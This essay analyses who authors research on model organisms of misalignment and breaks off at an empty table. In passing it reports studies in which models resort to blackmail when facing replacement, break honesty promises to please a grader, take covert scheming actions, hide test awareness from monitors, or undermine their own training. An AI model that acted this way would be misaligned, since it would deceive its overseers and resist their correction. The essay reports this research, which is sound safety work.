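# Who wrote it, the lab or outsiders? Authorship of research on model organisms of misalignment

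## Model organisms and why their authorship matters

A model organism of misalignment is an AI model that researchers deliberately train to behave badly so that they can study the behaviour. A model is misaligned when it acts on aims its developers and users did not want, for example by flattering people, cheating on a task or hiding what it is doing. The name comes from biology, where scientists study human disease in mice and fruit flies. Most model organisms of misalignment are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and researchers usually make them by training an existing model further.

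In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to favour Italian dishes whenever food came up and otherwise to behave normally. This quirk is harmless, but such a model is useful because its makers know exactly what is wrong with it. They can run a detection tool on it and mark the tool's findings right or wrong. They can't do this with an off-the-shelf model because they have no known answer to check the findings against.

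### Why build one instead of waiting

The founding argument for model organisms came from a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), by Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues, who all worked at Anthropic, starts from the observation that the field had almost no strong empirical evidence for the failures that worried researchers most. Its leading example is a model that performs well in training in order to get deployed, and then pursues some other goal. A model that deceives well will pass the tests meant to catch it, so researchers who wait for one to appear may get no data on the worst cases. If they build the deception in themselves, they know it is there, and they can find out what makes it stronger and which remedies remove it.

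Later work follows this plan quite closely. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) induced clear, controlled failures in models to test whether a particular training method reduces or worsens misbehaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) gave each of its five organisms a well-behaved twin, so that a tester can check that a tool is detecting the planted fault and not a side effect of the extra training.

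Hubinger and colleagues also had a political purpose. They wanted evidence strong enough to produce a scientific consensus, like the one on the ozone layer that made the Montreal Protocol possible, because labs and governments might one day have to accept costly requests such as a pause in building larger models. People expected to act on that evidence have reason to ask who produced it.

One commenter on the original post complained of "a ton of spoonfeeding" in the proposed experiments and argued that a model's behaviour under heavy steering reveals little about what it would do without any. The post had already partly addressed this objection with a scale of realism. At the lowest level, a model can misbehave when researchers train or tell it to. At higher levels, the behaviour appears under special circumstances, then under normal training, and finally even when the developers have trained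 against it.

That scale also matters for authorship. Anyone with a downloadable model and a modest budget can work at the bottom, but the upper end requires something close to a company's real training process, most of which companies keep private. Outsiders can get partway up. Szablewski and colleagues planted some of their quirks by rerunning a stage of the training of OLMo, a model whose whole training process is public. But they used a version with about a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and they concede that such models are probably too small for more sophisticated misbehaviour.

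### What goes into a paper

A paper of this kind needs at least seven things, which can come from different places. Somebody poses the question. Somebody does the daily work of building the organism, running the experiments and writing them up. A more experienced researcher usually supervises. Somebody pays the salaries, and the same funder or another pays for the computing power. The team needs access to models, which may be free to download, open to paying customers, or available only inside the company that made them. If the work involves a company's staff or secrets, the company may have to give permission to publish.

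Scientific journals already have standard terms for much of this. *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) sets out the taxonomy's 14 roles with examples. Choosing the research question falls under "conceptualization", and the daily work falls under "investigation", "software" and several other roles. "Supervision" includes mentorship from outside the core team, so it fits a lab employee who advises someone else's project. Providing computing power comes under "resources". "Funding acquisition" credits whoever won the grant but not whoever paid it. No role covers permission to publish. That is reasonable for a scheme about contributions, but a party that can stop a paper has influence over the literature even if it runs no experiments.

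Whoever makes the small, daily decisions in training a model organism partly decides the result, even when a senior person had the idea. Szablewski and colleagues installed the same quirks at similar strength by different methods and found that the choice of method strongly affected whether detection tools worked. One tool identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in organisms that the team had trained directly, and 16.3% of the time in organisms that had learned it by imitating another model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) of Northeastern University add that careless training can damage a model's general abilities, which then distorts what the tools appear to find. They reviewed eleven earlier works and found that none had fully reported how well its organisms could still hold an ordinary conversation.

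Papers mix the seven ingredients in ways that a single label hides. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models with hidden behaviours for others to practise on. Five of its eleven authors list Anthropic as their affiliation, and five list the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which Anthropic funds and mentors researchers for four months. The remaining author lists the University of Freiburg and MATS, an independent programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, and one of the fellows also lists both. The models are versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, but the team generated some of its material with a "helpful-only" Claude, a variant of Anthropic's model without the usual refusals. One could defend calling it either a lab paper or a paper by fellows with lab help.

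Outsiders' research can also depend on a lab's model. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that training on one narrow task can make a model misbehave broadly. Their affiliations are nonprofits, universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute, with no frontier lab among them. Their main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions after the training and to none before it. They also used GPT-4o to grade the answers. They could not have run that experiment without a product that OpenAI controls.

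Even the founding post drew on ideas from outside the labs. The lab staff who wrote it were recruiting for a lab team, and they thanked a long list of people for ideas, including Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research. Funding can also link labs to outside research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes an AI Safety Fund that supports independent research through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

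### Affiliation, attribution and counterfactual impact

These three terms are easy to run together, and most of the trouble starts when people do.

An affiliation is the organisation printed beside an author's name. *Ten simple rules for being a co-author on a many-author non-empirical paper* (2025) recommends the convention that it should reflect where the author did the work. An author may have several affiliations, and this is not unique to AI. *A spatial-institutional analysis of researchers with multiple affiliations* cites a study of 20.5 million articles in which almost one in three of those from 2019 had an author with more than one. *A first look at multiple institutional affiliations* lists research resources, networks and personal income among the likely motives. An additional affiliation can therefore mean a second workplace or a source of equipment or money.

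Attribution uses those names to assign a paper, or a share of it, to an organisation such as Anthropic or Freiburg. This requires a counting rule, and sensible people choose different ones. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* credits a fellowship programme as host even where only the acknowledgements mention it, while *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024* mostly leaves out collaborations.

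Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person, programme or grant. Nobody can read it off a paper, because the alternative never took place. It can also be partial. Commenters on the *TAI safety bibliographic database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of very powerful AI, argued over whether to include work that might have existed even if nobody had worried about safety. One thought that similar papers would probably have come out within three years anyway, but found it unreasonable to demand that a paper be irreplaceable. On that view, the impact of a good paper may be that the work appears a year or two sooner, which can still matter a lot in a field that moves this fast.

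A hypothetical example shows how much attribution and impact can differ. Suppose ten papers on model organisms appear in a year: three entirely from labs, three entirely from outside groups, and four by fellows with lab mentors. Outsiders wrote 30% of the papers if the mixed ones are credited to the labs, and 70% if they are credited to the fellows. The impact of outside work depends on which papers lab staff would have written anyway. With the same affiliations, outside researchers added four papers if lab staff would have written three of the mixed papers and none of the purely outside ones, and seven if lab staff would have written none of either kind.

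The claim is that the label "lab" or "outside" is often ambiguous for this research, and that the ambiguity spoils estimates of what outside work adds. The label could be ambiguous without spoiling the estimates. If only one paper in twenty were mixed, the rule for counting mixed papers could change the outsiders' share by at most five percentage points, which would affect few decisions. If four in ten are mixed, as in the invented year, the share is close to meaningless unless the counting rule is stated.

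### Who needs the answer

Funders have the most direct stake in authorship because they need to know whether they are paying for research that the labs would have done anyway. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and the UK's AI Security Institute among the field's grantmakers. A fellowship paper with a lab mentor is hard for a funder to judge, because the grant may have produced work that no lab had time for, or it may have covered a salary that a very rich company would otherwise have paid.

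A researcher deciding where to work cannot easily tell whether a lab's impressive papers mean that the lab makes people more productive or that it attracts people who would have done well anywhere. The compiler of the company papers list leaned towards the second explanation and thought that the value of a lab's output mostly indicates whether good researchers want to work there. Papers from an outside programme are similarly hard to interpret, since a newcomer cannot tell from the title page how much of the work depended on a mentor's access.

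Authorship also matters to readers who want to know how independent a finding is. Owain Evans, who co-wrote the GPT-4o study, described a result in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned investing in Google or OpenAI. A reader may fairly weigh that finding differently depending on whether Anthropic, a competitor or neither helped produce it. Authorship matters even more for a reassuring result about a lab's own model.

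One could reasonably argue that authorship is a distraction and only the quality of the research matters. This is largely right when the question is whether a finding is true. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), both at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, repeated the GPT-4o experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and got the same effect, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models. That result is better evidence of how far to trust the original claim than the affiliations listed on the paper. Similarly, Wang and colleagues ran new tests on 19 of the released organisms, from the group that includes the food-loving models, and found that one detection tool did better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, a pattern that could not have been found by looking at who made them.

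Both checks relied on models that outsiders could obtain. When a model organism exists only inside a company, nobody else can repeat the experiment, so readers again have to ask who ran it and who could have stopped its publication. The view also doesn't help funders, because two equally good papers can justify very different grants if a lab's own staff would have published one a month later and nobody would otherwise have written the other.

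## Fellowships and mentorship by lab staff

A title page does not show who thought of a project or who paid for it, but the programmes behind many of these papers publish their terms for applicants, which usually cover pay, the computing budget and how fellows get their projects. Programmes write these documents to attract applicants, so they are better evidence of who signs the contract than of how much freedom a fellow has.

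### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellowship began with a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would work full-time with its researchers for six months from March 2025. The pilot formalised an existing practice, as Anthropic staff had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. Anthropic gave applicants five examples of earlier research on model organisms and marked three as connected with such collaborations. Outsiders were therefore contributing to this literature through Anthropic mentors before the fellowship began.

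The programme then grew quickly. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. The next cohort starts in January 2027, and not all of its fellows will study safety. USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school advertising the programme to its students, lists five tracks for that cohort: safety, security, computing performance, reinforcement learning, and an economics and policy track at the Anthropic Institute.

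The fellowship's terms have changed. For autumn 2025, Anthropic offered two months at $2,100 a week, with another four months if the collaboration went well. By March 2026 it was offering four months at $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing and further money for other research costs. Over four months, that is roughly $67,000 for the fellow and $60,000 for computing, not counting the mentor's time.

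Anthropic pays for all this but does not employ the fellows. Its 2025 posting called the scheme an "external collaboration program" and said that an unnamed "third-party talent partner" would employ them. Constellation, an independent research centre in Berkeley, handles applications and interviews for Anthropic and runs the Berkeley workspace that many fellows use. Others use a shared space in London or work remotely. A fellow can therefore be employed by one organisation, work in the building of another and take advice from a third. By convention, an affiliation should reflect where the author did the work, but this does not make clear which organisation such a fellow should list.

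Fellows mostly work on models that anyone can get. In the pilot, every project was to use open models or public APIs, the interfaces through which programmers pay to use a company's models. The next posting kept the rule in similar words. But in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that fellows would "primarily" use external infrastructure. That allows for lab-only inputs, meaning models, data or tools that only a frontier lab can supply, and the fellows on AuditBench benefited from one, the helpful-only Claude. The difference matters for credit because anyone with the money and the idea could in principle have done a project on public models.

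Anthropic's mentors usually propose the project ideas, and fellows "choose and shape" one in close collaboration with them. Each project has to fit the company's research priorities and aim for a public output such as a paper. In the pilot, Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author, the position that in machine learning normally goes to whoever did most of the work.

In one project that Anthropic files under model organisms, fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several labs turned to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or their goals clashed with the company's. In another, on what its team called subliminal learning, a "student" model picked up a "teacher" model's preference for owls by training on number sequences the teacher had generated.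 Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when both had started from the same base model.

The mentors on the second project included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who does not work there. So fellows paid by Anthropic can get some of their supervision from outside the company.

#### How many fellows publish

In an earlier call for applicants, Anthropic said that over 80% of its first cohort produced papers. It repeated the figure for "previous cohorts" in its early 2026 postings, and on its current page it gives the share of fellows publishing work from the fellowship as over 65%. These figures are too imprecise to show that the programme grew too fast and became less productive.

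The first cohort was small. If it had the planned 10 to 15 people, "over 80%" means 9 to 13 of them. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, or publish a blog post without producing a paper. Timing could matter more than either. Suppose that 40 of the 200 fellows are still in their placements or have just finished. If 130 have published, that is 65% of everyone but 81% of the 160 who have had time to publish. A delay of a few months could therefore explain the whole drop, but checking this would require a rate for each cohort.

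Neither percentage gives the number of papers, which anyone measuring the literature needs. If 130 fellows published, that could mean 130 papers with one fellow each, or 26 papers with five each, as on AuditBench. Anthropic refers readers to its research blog for a full list of projects, so an outsider could count them.

### MATS and its borrowed mentors

MATS is a nonprofit that selects and pays its own fellows but finds most of their mentors at other organisations. In its call for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years and more than 150 papers with fellows among the authors. That is about one paper for every three fellows, but this ratio doesn't show what share of fellows published. It would be the same if a third of them each published alone or if all of them published in teams of three, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's percentages.

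MATS provides less money than Anthropic. Fellows in the 12-week summer programme received $15,000, a computing budget of $12,000, and housing, meals and travel. For the 10-week autumn programme, which ended on December 4, MATS offered $5,000 a month and doubled the monthly computing budget to $8,000, still about half of what an Anthropic fellow gets. MATS also provides some of the supervision through its research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors every week to help with strategy and clear obstacles.

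For model organisms the most relevant part of MATS is its Anthropic stream, a group of eleven Anthropic researchers who share one application process and often supervise projects together. MATS's *Anthropic*, the description of that stream, puts model organisms first among its research areas. It also sets out how a project begins:

1. Anthropic runs a pitch session at the start of the programme, where researchers present projects they would like to see done. Fellows have the option to pitch ideas of their own.
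2. Fellows spend about a week trying projects out and looking for problems, and then submit their preferences.
3. From the second week each fellow has a project, and whoever pitched it becomes the primary mentor. Other supervisors may join as co-mentors.

In the general description of its summer programme, MATS calls the primary mentor the "main decision-maker on key milestones" and the first person to ask for advice. But the mentor need not come from Anthropic. According to the same description, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch at Anthropic's session. A fellow could get a project there from a nonprofit or a direct competitor, so the session alone is not enough reason to credit the idea to Anthropic.

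The source of funding after the programme is less clear. Fellows in the Anthropic stream frequently receive funding and further mentorship to finish their research, which usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. MATS also has a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about three-quarters of all fellows continue into it. The stream's description does not specify whether the later money comes from MATS, Anthropic or somebody else. If a lab pays for the final months, it has partly funded a paper that began on a nonprofit's budget, but the affiliations on the title page may not show this.

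Google DeepMind's researchers use a list of proposed projects instead of a pitch session. According to MATS's *Google DeepMind*, the mentors circulate the list shortly before the start, with a primary mentor for each project. Fellows read about the projects, question the mentors and rank their favourites, and the mentors then form teams that satisfy as many preferences as possible. One sample project is to make a model organism of exploration hacking, in which a model undermines its own training by avoiding the behaviour that the training is meant to reinforce. Another is to make a model that disguises its internal activity from tools that read it. A fellow who built either would be working on a question that someone at Google DeepMind had already proposed.

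OpenAI's stream stays even closer to the mentors' own work. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* says that most fellows will join one or two mentors on a project that fits the mentors' ongoing research, and it leaves the entry for how fellows select a project blank. One sample topic is monitoring a model's written reasoning with the help of data from OpenAI's live services. No outside group could get that data without the company's help, so a paper built on it would depend on OpenAI far more than one that used only downloadable models, even if MATS paid the fellow's stipend in both cases.

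### The labs' own schemes

OpenAI now has a programme much like Anthropic's. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship for external researchers in April 2026, running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors, and may work at Constellation's building in Berkeley or remotely. By the end, they must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) treats the fellowship as part of a wider trend of AI developers paying for outside research.

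OpenAI is more explicit than Anthropic about access. Its fellows receive credits for its public API but no access to internal systems, and Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness* adds that they will work mainly with open models and public APIs. OpenAI is vaguer about who chooses the projects. The announcement lists priority areas and describes the research as independent, but it does not explain whether fellows bring their own questions or take them from a mentor.

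OpenAI's *Residency 2026* describes a different arrangement, in which residents spend six months as full-time employees on one of the company's research teams. OpenAI launched the Residency in 2022 to replace its Scholars and Fellows programmes, moving away from a set curriculum and having residents join its teams on active projects. A resident's paper is an OpenAI paper under any sensible counting rule, however short the stay.

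Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is the *Student Researcher Program*, a paid internship that is not specific to safety. Participants work with a host team in a Google office for 12 to 24 weeks, at least four days a week. They must be enrolled on a degree course, so they may well list a university affiliation on a paper they wrote at Google.

Pay is a poor way to tell insiders from outsiders. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) puts OpenAI residents' salary at $210,000 a year. Anthropic does not employ its safety fellows, but their weekly stipend works out to about $200,000 a year.

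The word "fellow" is not a reliable sign of an outside researcher either. In October 2026 Anthropic advertised two further fellowships, one for scientists and engineers and one for people in fields such as philosophy, economics and law. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that these fellows will have four-month fixed-term contracts, normally at the company's San Francisco headquarters, and will build tests and datasets that show where Claude reasons badly. Material from an earlier group of more than 20 science fellows already feeds into Claude's training. NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law* gives the pay as $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months. The new fellows will be doing the company's own product work, so a count that treated every "Anthropic fellow" as an outside researcher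 would include them.

An address at Constellation is just as ambiguous. The centre recruits for Anthropic, hosts OpenAI's fellows and runs its own programme. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes that programme as pairing fellows with senior mentors for research on AI safety. Effective Altruism's *Astra Fellowship* lists a stipend of $8,400 a month and about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows from all three programmes could be working in the same Berkeley office with similar computing budgets.

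The table compares the main schemes. "Not stated" means the programme's public description does not settle the point, and "presumably" marks an inference based on the researcher working inside the company.

| Programme | Who pays | Who proposes the project | Who employs the fellow | Whose models | Who may delay publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | Mentors pitch; fellows choose and shape | An outside firm (2025 posting) | Mostly open models and public APIs | Not stated |
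| MATS, Anthropic stream | MATS; later funding not stated | Mentors pitch; fellows may pitch too | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| MATS, Google DeepMind stream | MATS | Mentors write a list; fellows rank it | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| MATS, OpenAI stream | MATS | Usually part of a mentor's ongoing research | Not stated | Not stated; some topics need OpenAI's data | Not stated |
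| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Mainly open models and public APIs | Not stated |
| OpenAI Residency | OpenAI | Residents join active team projects | OpenAI | Presumably OpenAI's | Presumably OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind student researchers | Google | Not stated | Google, as interns | Presumably Google's | Presumably Google |

The last column is the least satisfactory. All the fellowships aim for public results, but a lab could still reserve the right to read a paper first, ask for changes or delay it. The agreement that a fellow signs would presumably settle this, but the programmes' public descriptions don't reproduce it. Even without a formal right, a lab may have some informal power. All co-authors normally have to approve a paper before it goes out, so a mentor who is a co-author can delay it by not agreeing.

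### Whose project is a pitched project?

Much in the programme documents supports treating a paper as the lab's work if a lab employee proposed the project. Lab mentors supply most of the ideas, and in the Anthropic stream they also make the main decisions as the project goes on. Anthropic requires its own fellows' projects to fit its priorities, and it sometimes uses what they make. One early fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls that work a key component of the protections on its more capable models, so describing it as outside research would be rather misleading, even if technically defensible.

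Anthropic says, however, that fellows choose and shape their projects, which suggests that they have some control over the research. Choosing from a list of mentors' ideas gives them less control than shaping a project does. If mentors pitch 60 projects and fellows take up 15, the fellows have decided which ideas become papers, and that affects what the field learns, but all 15 ideas still came from the mentors. Fellows can also pitch their own ideas, but neither Anthropic nor MATS reports how often these pitches are accepted. An older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* also said that people could apply with their own proposals, but warned that this route was likely to be more selective.

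Shaping probably matters more. Google DeepMind's mentors give guidance once a week and expect fellows to run the experiments and make low-level decisions on their own most of the time. The Anthropic stream is looking for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". With model organisms, low-level decisions can change the answer, as the choice of training method did for the food-loving models. A mentor may therefore supply the whole question while the fellow strongly influences the findings through choices that nobody discussed at the weekly meeting.

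The inference also credits a company with one person's idea. MATS likens applying to its streams to applying to PhD supervisors, who often give their students a topic. Universities rarely have to divide the credit because student and supervisor share an affiliation. Mentors outside the labs also propose projects. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that takes MATS fellows, chooses projects to suit both its own research goals and the fellow's preferences, and the mentors of a MATS stream on cybersecurity assign the direction and leave the tactics to fellows. A rule that credited every paper to the employer of whoever had the idea would have to apply to these groups too. Fellows would then get almost no credit anywhere, although they do most of the work and are usually the first authors.

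These papers seem better described as joint work, with the lab's share much larger in some programmes than in others. For a typical paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic supplies most of the question and the supervision, and all of the fellow's pay and computing. The fellow does most of the work, mostly using models that anybody could use. In MATS's Anthropic stream, the question and supervision also come largely from lab staff, but MATS pays for the fellow and the computing, at least until the programme ends. The same mentor could pitch the same project in both programmes and get two very similar papers, only one of which MATS's donors would have helped fund.

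Programme documents can't show whether the labs would have done the projects anyway. The most useful evidence would be a record of the pitches no fellow chose. If lab staff later did most of those projects, fellows are mainly speeding up the labs' research. If most were dropped, the fellows' papers are much closer to a net addition. Anthropic and MATS must know roughly which is true of their own pitch sessions, but neither has published the figures.

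## Secondments, joint posts, lab grants and shared projects

A researcher who has never held a fellowship can still depend on a frontier lab for a salary, office space, a grant or access to a model. Some of these ties let the lab choose the research question and withhold evidence, while others give it little more than a mention in the acknowledgements.

### Joint posts and secondments

MATS describes Sam Bowman as the leader of a research group on AI alignment and welfare at Anthropic, on leave from New York University, where he is an associate professor. His leave makes the case fairly easy. Anthropic directs his work for now, so a paper he writes there is Anthropic's, and his NYU post is mostly a job he can presumably return to. Still, someone who found him on a list of NYU professors could wrongly conclude that a MATS paper he supervised had a university mentor.

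UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists Zico Kolter as head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and as an adviser to its research fund, the Alignment Project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* also identifies him as a member of OpenAI's board. A paper from his department would still be university research, because a board seat doesn't put OpenAI in charge of a professor's experiments. But readers would want to know about the connection, and a printed affiliation might not reveal it.

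In a secondment, an employer lends somebody to another organisation and keeps their post open. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for hidden misbehaviour, announced a similar arrangement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), under which a team of six would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. This is only loosely a secondment, because the six go as Apollo's assessors and not as extra staff for OpenAI's own projects.

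OpenAI keeps a good deal of control over what Apollo's team sees. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. The company may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and it chooses which employees the team may interview.

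The terms for publication are more balanced. According to Apollo's summary, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi thinks all this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by December 4 Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite answer.

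OpenAI agreed different terms with the other groups in the pilot. METR, which also evaluates frontier models, can choose what to investigate in one of its two evaluations. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

The pilot concerns OpenAI's real models, not model organisms, but a study of model organisms on the same terms would raise an awkward question about affiliation. Its authors would have done the work at OpenAI, yet readers would need to see the name "Apollo Research" to know that the authors answer to someone else.

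### Lab money in a shared fund

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, list only research institutes in Tübingen, Germany, as their affiliations. They wanted to know whether tools that read a model's internal activity can detect when it has recognised a test without mentioning it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, a downloadable Chinese model, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged that it was facing a test, and to keep that judgement out of its written reasoning. The sign marks when the model has made this judgement, so they could check the tools against it. None of the three kinds of tool they tried could reliably predict the sign.

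The team's acknowledgements credit the Alignment Project, a fund whose backers include two frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several public bodies and philanthropies also back it. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million, about a fifth, from OpenAI. Transformer reported at the launch that Anthropic would provide computing resources.

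The evidence that lab funding reached Tübingen is weak, however. The most specific record, ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026), names the grantor as the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the parent department of UK AISI. The grant pays for five researchers to study models' awareness of tests full-time for two years. OpenAI's contribution seems to take a different route, since OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* mentions that a separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer it.

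That doesn't quite rule out an indirect effect. OpenAI describes its grant as increasing the number of already vetted projects that the fund could support. At the average grant size, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. Only the fund's ranking could show whether the Tübingen proposal depended on that money. If it ranked among the best 48, the other backers could have funded it anyway, but if it ranked lower, OpenAI's money may have made its funding possible, whichever funder signed the agreement.

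The labs' influence over the questions also looks small, though not zero. OpenAI states that its money does not affect the selection process. Anthropic had joined by the launch, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic could therefore influence which projects won, though it may not have done so. Selection ruled out most applicants, as more than 800 teams applied and 101 reached the shortlist.

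UK AISI was more directly involved in the research. Its guidance gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to refine their proposals with a "research sponsor", who did not sit on the final panel. UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that they would own any intellectual property they developed, but that the Alignment Project would get a licence to use it. Limits on publication would depend on the funding source and the type of project. ELLIS Institute Tübingen has promised to release its results openly, including its recipes for training model organisms.

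OpenAI's products are more visible in the paper than its funding. Donnelly and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to generate 164,470 fictional documents for training the organism, and a newer OpenAI model to judge whether the organism's reasoning mentioned a test. They could probably have used other companies' models for both jobs. They also reported a poor result for a method they borrowed from Anthropic, one of the fund's backers. Its median score was 0.531, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while their own variant reached 0.717.

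Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million, an average of roughly $450,000 each, from another joint fund, the AI Safety Fund. Apollo's grant was for monitors that try to catch a scheming AI agent from its outward behaviour. The fund had asked for proposals on set topics, so it chose the general subject even if the applicants chose the project. Apollo has received money from a fund run by the labs' association as well as access from OpenAI. The two ties are quite different, because the monitors in the grant don't need to see inside a model.

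### Shared projects

Apollo and OpenAI were working together well before the pilot. One of their joint studies is about reward-seeking, in which a model tries to satisfy the grader (whatever scores its answers) instead of doing what its users or developers want. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want anyway.

To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences are reversed. Then they gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to choose between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise to be honest. They planted the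 beliefs through training because a model that only read such odd claims in a prompt might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

The team applied this method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a later snapshot the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

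Only OpenAI could supply those snapshots, because customers had access to the finished o3 but not to partly trained versions. An outside group could try the same experiment on OLMo, a small model with a public training process, but a null result there would be weak evidence about a model as capable as o3. Using snapshots without safety training makes the effect of the other training easier to see, but it leaves open how far the o3 that customers used had the same fault.

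Another part of the study needed much less from OpenAI because it used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. The opposing beliefs shifted this model's behaviour towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points. In model organisms that others had made by training it to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points. In a forum comment that appears to refer to this paper, co-author Schoen mentions that Redwood Research had created some of these organisms separately.

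OpenAI thus supplied the essential models, Redwood apparently supplied some of the organisms, and researchers from Apollo and OpenAI wrote the paper together. The title page gives a contact at each organisation but doesn't show who devised the method. Outsiders with enough computing power could have done the gpt-oss experiments alone, but they could not have shown the more important result, that reward-seeking grew during o3's training.

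The two organisations' earlier work on scheming, where a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own aims, depended on OpenAI in a similar way. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to think about a set of anti-scheming principles before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding task-relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3. Checking this result involved reading the models' private reasoning, which ordinary users can't see.

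OpenAI owned the hidden reasoning, and Apollo spent a very long time reading it. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* introduces Schoen as someone who may have read as much of it as anyone in the world.

A government can also depend on a lab's permission. UK AISI tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage AI research when acting as assistants in a simulated lab. One was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, which the institute, even with public funding, could not have tested without Anthropic's cooperation.

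A lab employee's name on a paper does not always mean this kind of dependence. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has seven authors: Teun van der Weij and three others at Apollo, Gabriel Wu of OpenAI, Richard Qi of Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood. They propose a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common as a model trains, and test it on several training set-ups. A note under the author list attributes the research agenda and the broader judgements about AI risk to the Apollo authors alone.

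That note gives Apollo the best claim to the question. It doesn't show who did the rest of the work, and neither do the affiliations, because a lab employee might contribute private data or only good ideas and criticism. Anyone with the skill could have worked out the mathematics outside a lab, and the experiments required a lab only if they used private models or training runs. With open models, an outside group could have done the whole study, though perhaps not as well without Wu and Qi. Crediting the paper to "the labs" because two of its seven authors work at them would be hard to defend.

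### How much control each tie gives a lab

The table ranks these ties from the most control to the least. "Presumably" again marks an inference.

| Tie | Example | Question | Data | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
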